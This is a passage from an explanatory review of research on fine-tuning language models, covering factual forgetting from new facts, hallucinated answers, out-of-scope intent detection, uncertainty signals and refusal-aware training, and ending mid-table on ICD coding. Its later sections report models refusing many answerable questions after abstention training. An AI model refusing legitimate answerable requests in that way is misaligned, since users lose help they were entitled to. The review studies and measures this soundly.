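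Early stopping would have protected PaLM 2-S but not this small model, possibly because the small model was trained only on biographies, so every new person closely resembled the people it had already learned about. If so, early stopping may be a weaker safeguard when the new facts all come from the same narrow field as the old ones.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

The experiments so far gave the model no way to abstain. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, allowed it to say "I don't know". They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on trivia questions in two ways. One training set gave the correct answer wherever the 7B model could already produce it, and "I don't know" everywhere else. The other set did the same for the larger LLaMA 13B, so it contained some answers that were new to the smaller model. After one pass through the data,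 the two versions gave these results on 17,524 unseen questions:

| Model that supplied the training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 7,205 | 675 | 9,644 |
| LLaMA 13B | 8,390 | 1,168 | 7,966 |

With the larger model's answers, accuracy was 48% instead of 41%, and there were 73% more wrong answers. There were 1,678 fewer abstentions, 1,185 more correct answers and 493 more wrong ones, consistent with the identity given earlier. The increase in wrong answers ranged from 44% to 234%, depending on the number of passes. But Wee and Baghdadi note that the larger model's training set also contained fewer examples of "I don't know". Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the new facts or the missing abstentions caused the extra errors.

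To address that problem, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the answers in a set of real instruction data into individual claims and checked whether the model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall each claim before fine-tuning. They built three training sets in which the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims. Each set had 1,777 answered prompts and 302 refusals. After fine-tuning, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The unsupported counts below follow from the other two figures.

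| Known claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

Replacing half of the known claims with unknown ones produced about 1,600 more true claims and 4,000 more false ones. The number of refusals in training was the same, so the content of the answers must have changed how readily the model answered. A plausible explanation is that when the answered examples contain only known claims, the model can learn to answer what it knows and refuse the rest. Unknown claims in the answers make that distinction less clear in the training data.

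The effect was far from linear: the model trained on the half-known set was about as unreliable as the one trained on the fully unknown set. Answer length also differed, from 16.5 claims per answer in the fully known set to 12.6 in the fully unknown set, which may explain some of the differences.

### Forgetting without any change in coverage

Fine-tuning can also make a model lose facts it used to know, which greater willingness to answer cannot explain. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied this loss directly in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, another small open model, on 8,000 facts it knew very well and 8,000 it did not know. They repeatedly tested it on held-out facts that it had also known very well before training.

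During the first one or two passes, the model learned the form of the task, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it began to learn the unknown answers, that accuracy fell to 78%, and it stopped falling once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%. Neither training set contained examples of abstaining, since every question was answered, so the loss came from the new facts.

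Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, reached 85% to 86% accuracy with the mixed training set and 95% to 97% with known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less securely. On facts that the 1.5B model got right with some prompts and wrong with others, mixed training cut accuracy from 64% to 43%.

Training on known facts still did some harm. Before fine-tuning, the 1.5B model was only about 15% to 17% accurate on weakly known facts, which it had never given as its most probable answer during the initial sorting. Training on well-known facts alone cut that accuracy to 4% or 5%, while the mixed training set left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on well-known facts makes it harder for the model to retrieve weakly known ones.

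### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for the forgetting. If the model learns to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant fact, any set of unknown facts should cause similar forgetting. If the model runs out of capacity, forgetting should increase with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations in the model, forgetting should depend on how similar the new and old facts are.

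To separate these explanations, they taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names spliced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The training was otherwise the same, and the model learned all the new facts in every case. Training on a million facts about places with spliced names cut accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was never more than 4 points, even with a million of them.

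They also made names of intermediate kinds by replacing one or two pieces of a spliced name with random text. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine, measured before fine-tuning, between the model's internal representations of the invented names and those of real cities, and it equals 1 when two representations point in the same direction.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
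|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The results are strong evidence that the model does not forget what it knew simply because it runs short of capacity, since a million unrelated facts used capacity but did little harm. They also show that a habit of answering is not enough to explain the forgetting, because every group of names gave the same practice in answering.

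These results do not rule out a habit of answering, because the held-out test contained only facts that the model had known well. Such a habit would do most of its damage on questions whose answers the model never knew. The biographies in Becker and colleagues' experiment included many such questions, and there the model became much less willing to refuse. Fine-tuning on unknown facts may well make the model both guess more often and forget facts it knew.

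### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simplified model of memory. Each subject x, such as Milan, has a key kₓ, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer y, such as Italy, has its own list uᵧ. The memory is a matrix W, the sum of u kᵀ over all the stored pairs of answers and subjects. The score of answer y for subject x is

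score = uᵧᵀ W kₓ

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. A training step on a new subject j with answer a adds η(uₐ − ū)kⱼᵀ to the matrix. Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old subject h, the score of answer y therefore changes by

change = η × uᵧᵀ(uₐ − ū) × kⱼᵀkₕ

The last factor is the overlap between the new key and the old one. Suppose all keys have length 1, and a training step raises the score of Greece by one unit for Bergadena. The same step raises the score of Greece by 0.7 units for a city whose key overlaps Bergadena's by 0.7, but by only 0.1 units for a subject whose key overlaps it by 0.1. If enough such steps push the score of Greece above that of Italy for Milan, the model forgets that Milan is in Italy.

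With many new facts, the pushes go towards different answers and partly cancel, so what remains resembles random noise. Its size depends on S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old subject. This gives the approximation

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m ÷ (η√(S/d)))

where m is the lead of the correct answer before fine-tuning, d is the length of the keys, and g is a function that falls as its input rises. The formula fits the finding that the model loses insecure facts more easily, since they have a smaller lead. It also fits the order of the four kinds of name in the table.

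The theory fits less well when scale and similarity vary together. If the measured similarities stand in for the overlaps, a million random identifiers give an S of about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, and ten thousand name-like places give about 10,000 × 0.71², or 5,000. The formula predicts more forgetting from the random identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. The measured cosines may overstate the overlap that matters, for example if all the keys share a large common component. Kaplan and colleagues describe the theory as qualitative and use it only to predict orderings, but with these inputs it gets this ordering wrong.

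A competing explanation is that the damage occurs in the model's attention. Standard language models alternate attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about invented people and found that learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in a question. The model got more facts wrong as this attention weakened.

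The evidence that weaker attention causes the errors is mixed. When Dang and colleagues penalised changes in the attention layers, the model kept more of its knowledge. But on one test of real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns stayed stable while their model forgot, and they reproduced the forgetting in a small network without attention layers. Forgetting can therefore occur without changes in attention, though such changes may contribute in some models.

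Dang and colleagues also found that the harm spread mainly through similar wording. After they trained the model on a reasoning task with unknown facts, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning but different wording. This is also relevant to the Bergadena result. Kaplan and colleagues call such names "semantic", but an invented name has no meaning of its own and resembles real names in its spelling.

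### Two remedies

Since new facts cause the forgetting, one remedy is to stop the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this with **attention-only training**, which updates the attention layers and leaves the feed-forward layers fixed. The model still learned the form of the task, with 94.6% accuracy on the known training facts, but it learned only 1% of the new ones. The next table compares this method with others on the 1.5B model.

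| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | none in training | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Models that learned less also forgot less when the training was outside the attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues trained one part of the feed-forward layers, the model learned 24% of the new facts and scored 88.3% on the held-out ones, between the two extremes. Their paper is inconsistent about how much of the attention block one can safely train. The results for the 1.5B model show that training all of it works as well as training a single part, but they write in their discussion of the larger models that only training a single part works.

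**Self-distillation** lets the model learn new facts but limits how far its other predictions move. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy, called the teacher. They then trained the model on everything with the loss

loss = task loss + λ × distillation loss

The task loss is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, and λ sets the strength of the second term. At each token, the distillation loss measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities p and the new model's probabilities q:

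Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The full version first sharpens or flattens both sets with a temperature setting.

To see how the model can satisfy both terms, suppose the teacher gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to Bergadena being in Italy, Spain and Greece, and the training answer is Greece. With λ and the temperature both set to 1, the total loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and certainty about Greece. At that point Greece has 0.6, Italy 0.25 and Spain 0.15, and the loss is 0.85. Raising Greece to 0.9 and splitting the rest equally increases the loss to 1.49. At the minimum, the model answers "Greece" but still ranks Italy above Spain, and training has disturbed its memory less than pushing Greece towards certainty would.

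In the experiment, self-distillation kept performance on held-out facts within about 2 points of its peak, while the model learned almost as many new facts as with ordinary training. LoRA recovered about 5 of the 15 lost points, and penalising changes in the weights did no better. Forgetting seems to depend on which predictions change, since applying the distillation loss only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

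The order of the training data also matters. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known ones. When known facts made up 20% of the data, the model answered questions about the invented people almost as well as one trained only on known facts. The same data in random order gave worse results. Filtering the data to keep only the best-known facts may not give the highest accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues found that training only on those facts gave 40.5% accuracy on their full test, while training on facts the model knew less reliably gave 43.6%.

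### Both effects in one model

All these tests used training data designed to separate known from unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They used a larger language model to judge how often the fine-tuned model's responses to 200 instructions were better than reference responses, counting ties as half. They also tested the fine-tuned model on 229 facts that the original model knew well.

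| Version | Preferred responses | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 0.820 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5% | 0.795 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 0.852 |
| Attention-only training | 47.2% | 0.860 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the same model became better at the task and worse at facts it used to know. This pattern matters most here, but the evidence for it is thin. The fall in factual score from 0.820 to 0.795 is about six questions out of 229, which could be chance. The preference scores also come from the fourth pass through the data, while the factual scores come from the fifth.

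Under ordinary fine-tuning, factual accuracy rose to 0.869 after the third pass, then dropped to 0.803 and 0.795. A developer who stopped after three passes would have seen no loss of facts. The drop from the peak is about 17 questions, although measuring from the peak makes any drop look larger. The later decline matches the controlled experiments, in which the model first learned the task and then forgot facts as it learned new ones.

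The gain in preferred responses was nearly 12 points, while the score varied by only one or two points between repeated runs. The evidence that the model improved at the task is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it lost facts it started with.

### What carries over to classifiers

None of these studies fine-tuned a language model for an ordinary classification task. Whether their results apply to a given classifier depends mainly on whether the model can infer the label from the text or has to recall it.

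In sentiment classification, the text usually contains everything the model needs. A pretrained model already understands the words in a review that complains about a broken zip and a late delivery, so fine-tuning mostly teaches it which labels to use and how to write them. This resembles training on known facts alone, after which the model's accuracy on other well-known facts stayed at about 96%. There is therefore little reason to expect much factual forgetting, although the model might still lose facts it knows only weakly.

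Medical codes are different, because each pairing of a phrase with a numeric code is an arbitrary fact, like the location of Bergadena. Random identifiers did little damage when they were the subjects of the questions. But when Kaplan and colleagues used name-like places as the subjects and random identifiers as the answers, performance fell by 41 points after training on a million facts. A coding model resembles the second case, because its inputs are similar disease names and its outputs are strings of digits. By analogy, learning new codes could damage its memory of codes for similar diseases, and the same risk extends to other biomedical identifiers.

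Dang and colleagues found that a few unknown facts did more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same type. This may also make codes more harmful to train on, if the model knows hardly any of the codes in a catalogue. Attention-only training would help little with codes, because it protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Self-distillation is more promising for codes, though attention-only training may be enough for sentiment.

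Limiting a model to a short list of labels does not protect its accuracy when it has to rely on memory. One of Dang and colleagues' tasks was a yes-or-no question about whether two people had studied subjects in the same field. The model was right 77.6% of the time when trained on known facts. When it was trained on this task with unknown people instead, its accuracy on people it already knew fell to 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The network without attention layers that Zucchet and colleagues tested was a simple classifier with 30 possible outputs. It could not invent a label, but learning new pairings still made it forget old ones.

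Many real tasks fall between classifying sentiment and assigning codes. For example, a company may have its own rules about which complaints count as refunds, and the model has to memorise some of those rules. Wrong training labels may also act like unknown facts, because the model has to memorise labels it cannot infer from the text. If it learns wrong labels as slowly as PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts, early stopping should limit the harm, but none of these experiments tested that.

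Forgetting could easily go unnoticed in a classifier, because accuracy on the trained labels may keep rising while the model forgets rare codes that the test set hardly covers, or facts it needs only to explain its answers. To detect the loss, a developer would have to ask the model the same factual questions before and after fine-tuning, as Kaplan and colleagues did with Alpaca.

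## Controlled experiments on unfamiliar inputs and abstention

A classifier in use will receive inputs it does not know how to classify, such as a request that fits no category or a phrase unlike anything in its training data. Experiments suggest that a fine-tuned model falls back on the answers its training data paired with inputs it could not handle. If all of those training inputs had labels, the model gives a label. Forgetting cannot explain this behavior, because the model never knew the answers for these inputs.

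### The default answer

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. The paper calls a training question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. For trivia questions, it measures unfamiliarity by counting the wrong answers among 12 sampled from the model.

In their explanation, the model can lower its training loss on a familiar question by linking the question to its answer. On an unfamiliar question it has little to link, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn which answers are common among unfamiliar questions. As in the earlier example of ambiguous messages, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. Suppose 70% of a classifier's unfamiliar training messages are labelled refunds, 20% shipping and 10%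 returns. The model then learns to give any message it does not recognise a 0.7 probability of refunds, and a program that prints the most probable label prints refunds for every such message.

The experiment closest to classification used MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, A to D. In the first training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the second model's towards 50% for B and 50% for C. If the default prediction for unfamiliar questions had followed the overall frequency of the letters in training, the second model would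 have kept some probability on A and D.

Kang and colleagues also trained models to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, a two-label classification task. Half of the familiar training answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar training answers were correct, the model became more likely to rate any unfamiliar answer as correct, and when they were all incorrect, it became more likely to rate any unfamiliar answer as incorrect.

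If training determines a model's default response to unfamiliar inputs, a developer can choose a better default. Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar, while a model trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers. A third model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was. The effect of the labels therefore depends on which examples have them, as well as how many do. This fits the biographies experiment of Becker and colleagues, in which equal numbers of refusals had different effects depending on what the answered examples contained.

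Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options scored 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when doing so scored 0.

The test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so "unfamiliar" here means hard rather than off-topic. These experiments do not show whether a topic classifier would treat a weather report like a hard message about an order.

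### Refusals before and after training

Ordinary fine-tuning on answers can remove refusals almost completely. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three small chat models on short factual questions for one pass through the data. They counted refusals on test questions before and after:

| Model | Test questions | Refusals before | Refusals after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
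| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,805 from NQ-Open | 106 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1,805 from NQ-Open | 98 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,805 from NQ-Open | 68 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,000 from TriviaQA | 77 | 10 |

Accuracy on NQ-Open rose by between 0.4 and 3.1 points, depending on the model and the method. Because Hu and colleagues excluded refusals from their evaluation, these figures don't show whether the models gave more wrong answers in total. Suppose that Llama's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 40% to 43%. Its wrong answers would still increase from 1,019 to 1,027, because it also answered more questions. The increase is small because these models refused few questions to begin with.

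Supervised training does not always make models abstain less. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. They tested the versions of Tülu 3 that its developers saved after each stage of training, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. The supervised stage made the model more accurate and better at abstaining on most kinds of unanswerable question. But abstention fell sharply on questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as what dose to give a dog of unstated weight. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind. The same problem arises in classification when a clinical note omits the detail needed to choose between two codes.

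*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made the smaller models in Google's Gemma family more accurate but also more likely to abstain on questions they should have answered. Whether training makes a model abstain more or less seems to depend on what the training examples show. Training on labels alone is an extreme case because no example shows abstention.

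The evidence from reinforcement learning is more one-sided. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Shi, Zhao and Song trained four small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned nothing, a scoring rule that favours guessing. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused 1% or none of them after training. The paper reports that this kind of training also improves mathematical reasoning. Abstention also fell in the Tülu series after the final training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

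Supervised training on worked solutions can have a similar effect without any rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models trained this way, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, although s1.1 had become more accurate on mathematics and science. When problems lacked information, the models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then supplied an invented fact. A language model judged which replies were abstentions and was right in 88% of the cases that people checked, so small differences between models may be unreliable.

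All of these models did question answering. Their results support the idea that training without examples of abstention makes a model abstain less often, but this cannot happen to a classifier that never abstained before fine-tuning.

### Out-of-scope requests in intent detection

In intent detection, a classifier identifies what a user wants, such as cancelling a card, from a list of supported requests. If a request is out of scope, meaning it is not on the list, the correct output is "unknown".

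*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) compares ChatGPT with UniNL, a smaller classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on the supported intents. UniNL rejects requests that are far from its training examples. ChatGPT received a list of the supported intents in its prompt, with five examples of each, and the researchers varied the length of the list. Another 20 intents were always out of scope. The table shows how many in-scope requests each system labelled correctly and how many out-of-scope requests it detected.

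| Supported intents | ChatGPT, in scope | ChatGPT, out of scope | UniNL, in scope | UniNL, out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 89% | 78% | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% | 75% | 89% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 73% | 88% |
| 30 | 92% | 48% | 83% | 78% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% | 87% | 77% |

ChatGPT labelled supported requests about equally well however many intents were listed, but with 40 intents it also labelled two thirds of the out-of-scope requests, which should have received no label. A test set without out-of-scope requests would have shown almost none of this decline. The fine-tuned classifier's performance declined much less, perhaps because it had a separate rule for rejecting requests.

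More labelled examples sometimes made ChatGPT worse at detecting out-of-scope requests. With 40 intents, going from one example of each to five raised its accuracy on supported requests from 77% to 87% and its overall accuracy from 66% to 69%, but the share of out-of-scope requests it detected fell from 46% to 33%. It therefore became more accurate while assigning unsupported labels to more out-of-scope requests. The examples were in the prompt and changed no weights, so this resembles fine-tuning but is not an instance of it. With 20 intents or fewer, five examples of each gave slightly better detection than one.

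The similarity of the labels seems to matter as well as their number. In a test without examples, Wang and colleagues used half of the intents in each of two collections as the supported list. ChatGPT detected 37% of out-of-scope requests when the intents came from ten different domains, but only 22% when they all concerned banking, even though the banking list was about half as long. A request for an unsupported banking service usually closely resembles a supported one. When given all 150 intents of the larger collection, ChatGPT also produced invalid labels, which were neither listed intents nor "unknown", for about 8.5% of test requests.

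The breadth of each label also affects how well models recognise out-of-scope requests. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) started with 20 narrow shopping intents, such as asking for laptops within a budget, and merged up to five of them into a broader one. Prompted language models became worse at recognising out-of-scope requests as the labels grew broader and as the number of labels rose from one to five. The performance of a fine-tuned SetFit model, a small text encoder with a classification head, fell less.

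The fine-tuned model did badly on real requests, however. When Arora and colleagues trained SetFit on supported intents only, it detected an average of 38% of out-of-scope requests across six datasets. On one set of shopping questions, it caught 2 of 91 out-of-scope requests. They then added artificial out-of-scope examples to the training data by deleting keywords or replacing them with random letters. For example, "looking for a gaming laptop" might become "looking for a XYCVD QSDER". Average detection rose to 49% and average F1 from 0.60 to 0.66, and the model caught 14 of the 91 shopping requests. But detection fell from 80% to 67% on one dataset, and on another the model missed all 56 out-of-scope requests with or without the extra examples. Garbled sentences are easy to make but probably look little like the sensible requests that a live system has to reject.

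Detecting more unsupported requests can lower accuracy on supported ones. In another test, Arora and colleagues first had the language model Mistral 7B choose a supported intent for each request. They then compared the model's internal representation of the request with those of that intent's training examples and rejected the request if the match was poor. On one dataset, this raised detection of unsupported requests from 21% to 95% but cut accuracy on supported requests from 69% to 41%.

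The two studies show that out-of-scope detection and accuracy on supported requests can move in opposite directions in a real classification task, so it is risky to infer one from the other. Neither study tests the same language model before and after fine-tuning.

### What happens to the signs of doubt

A model that always answers may still be less confident when it is wrong, and an outside program could use that difference to withhold some answers. The refusal counts above come from a larger test of whether fine-tuning preserves such signals. Hu and colleagues scored each answer for uncertainty in several ways and measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. These are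 the results for Llama 3.2 3B before and after fine-tuning with LoRA:

| Uncertainty signal | NQ-Open | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.742 → 0.752 | 0.859 → 0.873 | 0.677 → 0.738 |
| Low probability of the whole answer | 0.698 → 0.762 | 0.815 → 0.866 | 0.697 → 0.735 |
| Average spread of the token probabilities | 0.730 → 0.723 | 0.846 → 0.830 | 0.638 → 0.701 |
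| Classifier reading the model's internal state | 0.753 → 0.722 | 0.809 → 0.864 | 0.710 → 0.769 |

The signals based on disagreement and answer probability improved, and they improved again in all nine model-dataset combinations when Hu and colleagues trained every weight. The other two signals gave mixed results. On NQ-Open, the classifier that reads the internal state became worse for all three models.

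The improvement seems to come largely from answers taking a more consistent form. Before fine-tuning, a model may answer the same question with a single name one time and a full sentence the next. Afterwards its answers are short and uniform, so two samples that differ are more likely to differ in substance. Prompting the original model with examples of short answers did not make its answers to the factual questions more uniform, and the signals did not improve. On SQuAD, where the answer appears in a passage supplied with the question, the same kind of prompt made the answers more uniform, and the signals improved without any training.

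SQuAD is the closest of the three datasets to ordinary classification, because the model can take the answer from the text. A classifier's labels are also short and uniform before fine-tuning if its prompt lists them. Fine-tuning may therefore improve a classifier's uncertainty signals less than it did in these experiments.

Still, the results count against the idea that fine-tuning generally destroys signs of uncertainty. The fine-tuned models were more accurate, and some uncertainty signals better separated their right answers from their wrong ones. They would probably make fewer mistakes than the original models if both answered the same number of questions, but Hu and colleagues did not make this comparison. Such a result would be expected if the extra wrong answers come mainly from answering more often. AUROC also measures only ranking, so a model that gives every right answer a confidence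 of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 gets a perfect score despite being badly overconfident.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was much less likely to respond that a question had no answer after it was fine-tuned on questions with factual answers. A simple classifier could still tell answerable from unanswerable questions by reading the fine-tuned model's internal state, even when the classifier had been trained on the original model. The model still represented the distinction, but fine-tuning had mostly stopped it from affecting the model's responses. About 60 steps of training on examples of "I don't know" restored much of the lost behaviour. This may not hold for every kind of training, since *SEAT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new facts can displace the internal representations associated with abstention.

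### Training a model to refuse

If the model still carries signs of uncertainty, further training may restore them to its answers. The best-known method, R-Tuning (2023), relabels training questions that the model could not already answer as "I don't know", much as Kang and colleagues did in their trivia experiment. Similar methods are called refusal-aware training. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies the main difficulty as distinguishing what a model knows from what it does not.

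The gains can look better than they are. Shi, Wang and colleagues applied this training to their fine-tuned Llama and tested it on questions about real and invented concepts. F1 for refusing the right questions rose from 35% to 68%. But the gap between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions shrank, from 14 points to 9. If the two kinds of question were equally common, these figures imply the following rates:

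| | Refuses unanswerable questions | Refuses answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 24% | 10% |
| After refusal-aware training | 98% | 89% |

A model that refused everything would get an F1 of 67%. On some of the other tests the gap widened, so the training was not always this crude. Accuracy on the original task fell from 30.7% to 27.1%. Shi, Wang and colleagues instead propose resetting some of the weights to their values before fine-tuning, choosing those that matter for admitting ignorance but not for the task. This widened the gap on the same test to 36 points and kept task accuracy at 30.3%.

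Needless refusals were also common in a test of models that answer from retrieved documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared three models trained to abstain with the models they were built from. All three refused more of the unanswerable questions and attempted fewer of the answerable ones, and two attempted fewer than half of the answerable ones. The larger of those two, with 7 billion weights, refused 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 57% for its predecessor, but attempted only 43% of the answerable ones. The percentages imply 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions, so the training added about 98 correct refusals. The new model also refused 401 answerable questions, of which its predecessor had answered about 210 correctly. Those refusals avoided up to 191 wrong answers, so the training might still be worthwhile where errors are serious, but it would be a poor choice for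 a shop sorting messages.

Many inputs fall between answerable and unanswerable. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) tested questions about videos, including some where the video offered only enough evidence for a reasonable guess. After refusal-aware training, a small model refused 85% of these, and its refusal rate on fully answerable questions rose from 0.6% to 10.7%. When the training data also included examples of appropriate guesses, the two refusal rates were 47% and 7.1%, and the model still refused more than 92% of the unanswerable questions.

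Other experiments improved refusal much more relative to the accuracy they lost. Shi, Zhao and Song replaced 10% of the problems in their reinforcement learning with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for refusing them. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct then refused 85% of unanswerable word problems, compared with 8% after training on solvable problems only. Its accuracy was 85% instead of 90% on school mathematics, and 50% instead of 57% on competition problems. The smallest model's refusal rate hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. A language model wrote the unanswerable problems, and about 13% of those that Shi, Zhao and Song checked were not valid, so some of the training may have rewarded refusing solvable problems.

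The trained model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%. But that test contained no answerable ones, so a model that refused every factual question would have done at least as well.

An even smaller intervention can work when the model already notices the problem. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, used a single word problem about the cost of a phone call, with the initial price left out. They gave a copy of the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain. They then trained the model, without the instruction, to match the copy's token probabilities on that one problem for ten steps. This is a form of self-distillation, and it needs no correct labels. The results for Qwen3 4B on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science were:

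| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 90.3% | 74.8% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 90.0% | 76.7% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the phone problem | 87.1% | 86.1% | 3.2% |

When Li and Gu put the missing price back into the training problem, abstention on unanswerable questions stayed at 46%, so the effect depended on the price being missing. The choice of training problem also mattered. Two other unanswerable problems led to needless abstention rates above 6%, and two more produced almost no improvement.

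The drawback is probably small here because many of the test questions are visibly incomplete, and the model's reasoning often includes a mention of what is missing. For a classifier, an empty message or one about the weather is easy to reject, while one about a banking service missing from the list is harder. Examples labelled "unknown" should help most if they resemble the inputs the system must reject, but the garbled sentences in the intent experiments did not reliably do so.

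Relabelling unfamiliar examples also conflicts with a common reason for fine-tuning a classifier, which is to teach it labels it does not yet know. If a hospital's model knows few of the rare diagnosis codes, refusal-aware training would replace many of those codes with "unknown" in the training data. The model would invent fewer codes but would not learn those rare ones.

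## Applied studies of generated codes and topic labels

Medical coding is a hard test for a generative classifier because the permitted labels are numerous, arbitrary and similar to one another. To find out whether fine-tuning makes a model invent more labels, researchers have to count its invalid labels on the same inputs before and after training. Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) did this with eight models in *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, and invalid labels became rarer in all of them. Unsupported labels did not always become rarer. In part of the same study, and more clearly in a study of hospital notes, fine-tuning increased the number of both correct and incorrect codes.

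### Invalid codes before and after training

Lenz and colleagues worked with short German descriptions of tumours from a hospital in Mainz. Each description needs two codes. One comes from ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, where C34.2 covers cancers in the middle lobe of the lung. The other, an ICD-O topography code, comes from a separate cancer catalogue and records where in the body the tumour arose. The researchers turned public catalogues into 518,116 questions with answers, such as "What is the ICD-10 code for [diagnosis]?", and used LoRA to train models with 7 to 70 billion weights on them. They tested the models on 2,024 descriptions from the hospital's records, about a tenth of which also appeared word for word in the training data. These are the shares of invalid answers:

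| Model | ICD-10, before | ICD-10, after | ICD-O, before | ICD-O, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.05% | 0.02% | 18.17% | 0.64% |
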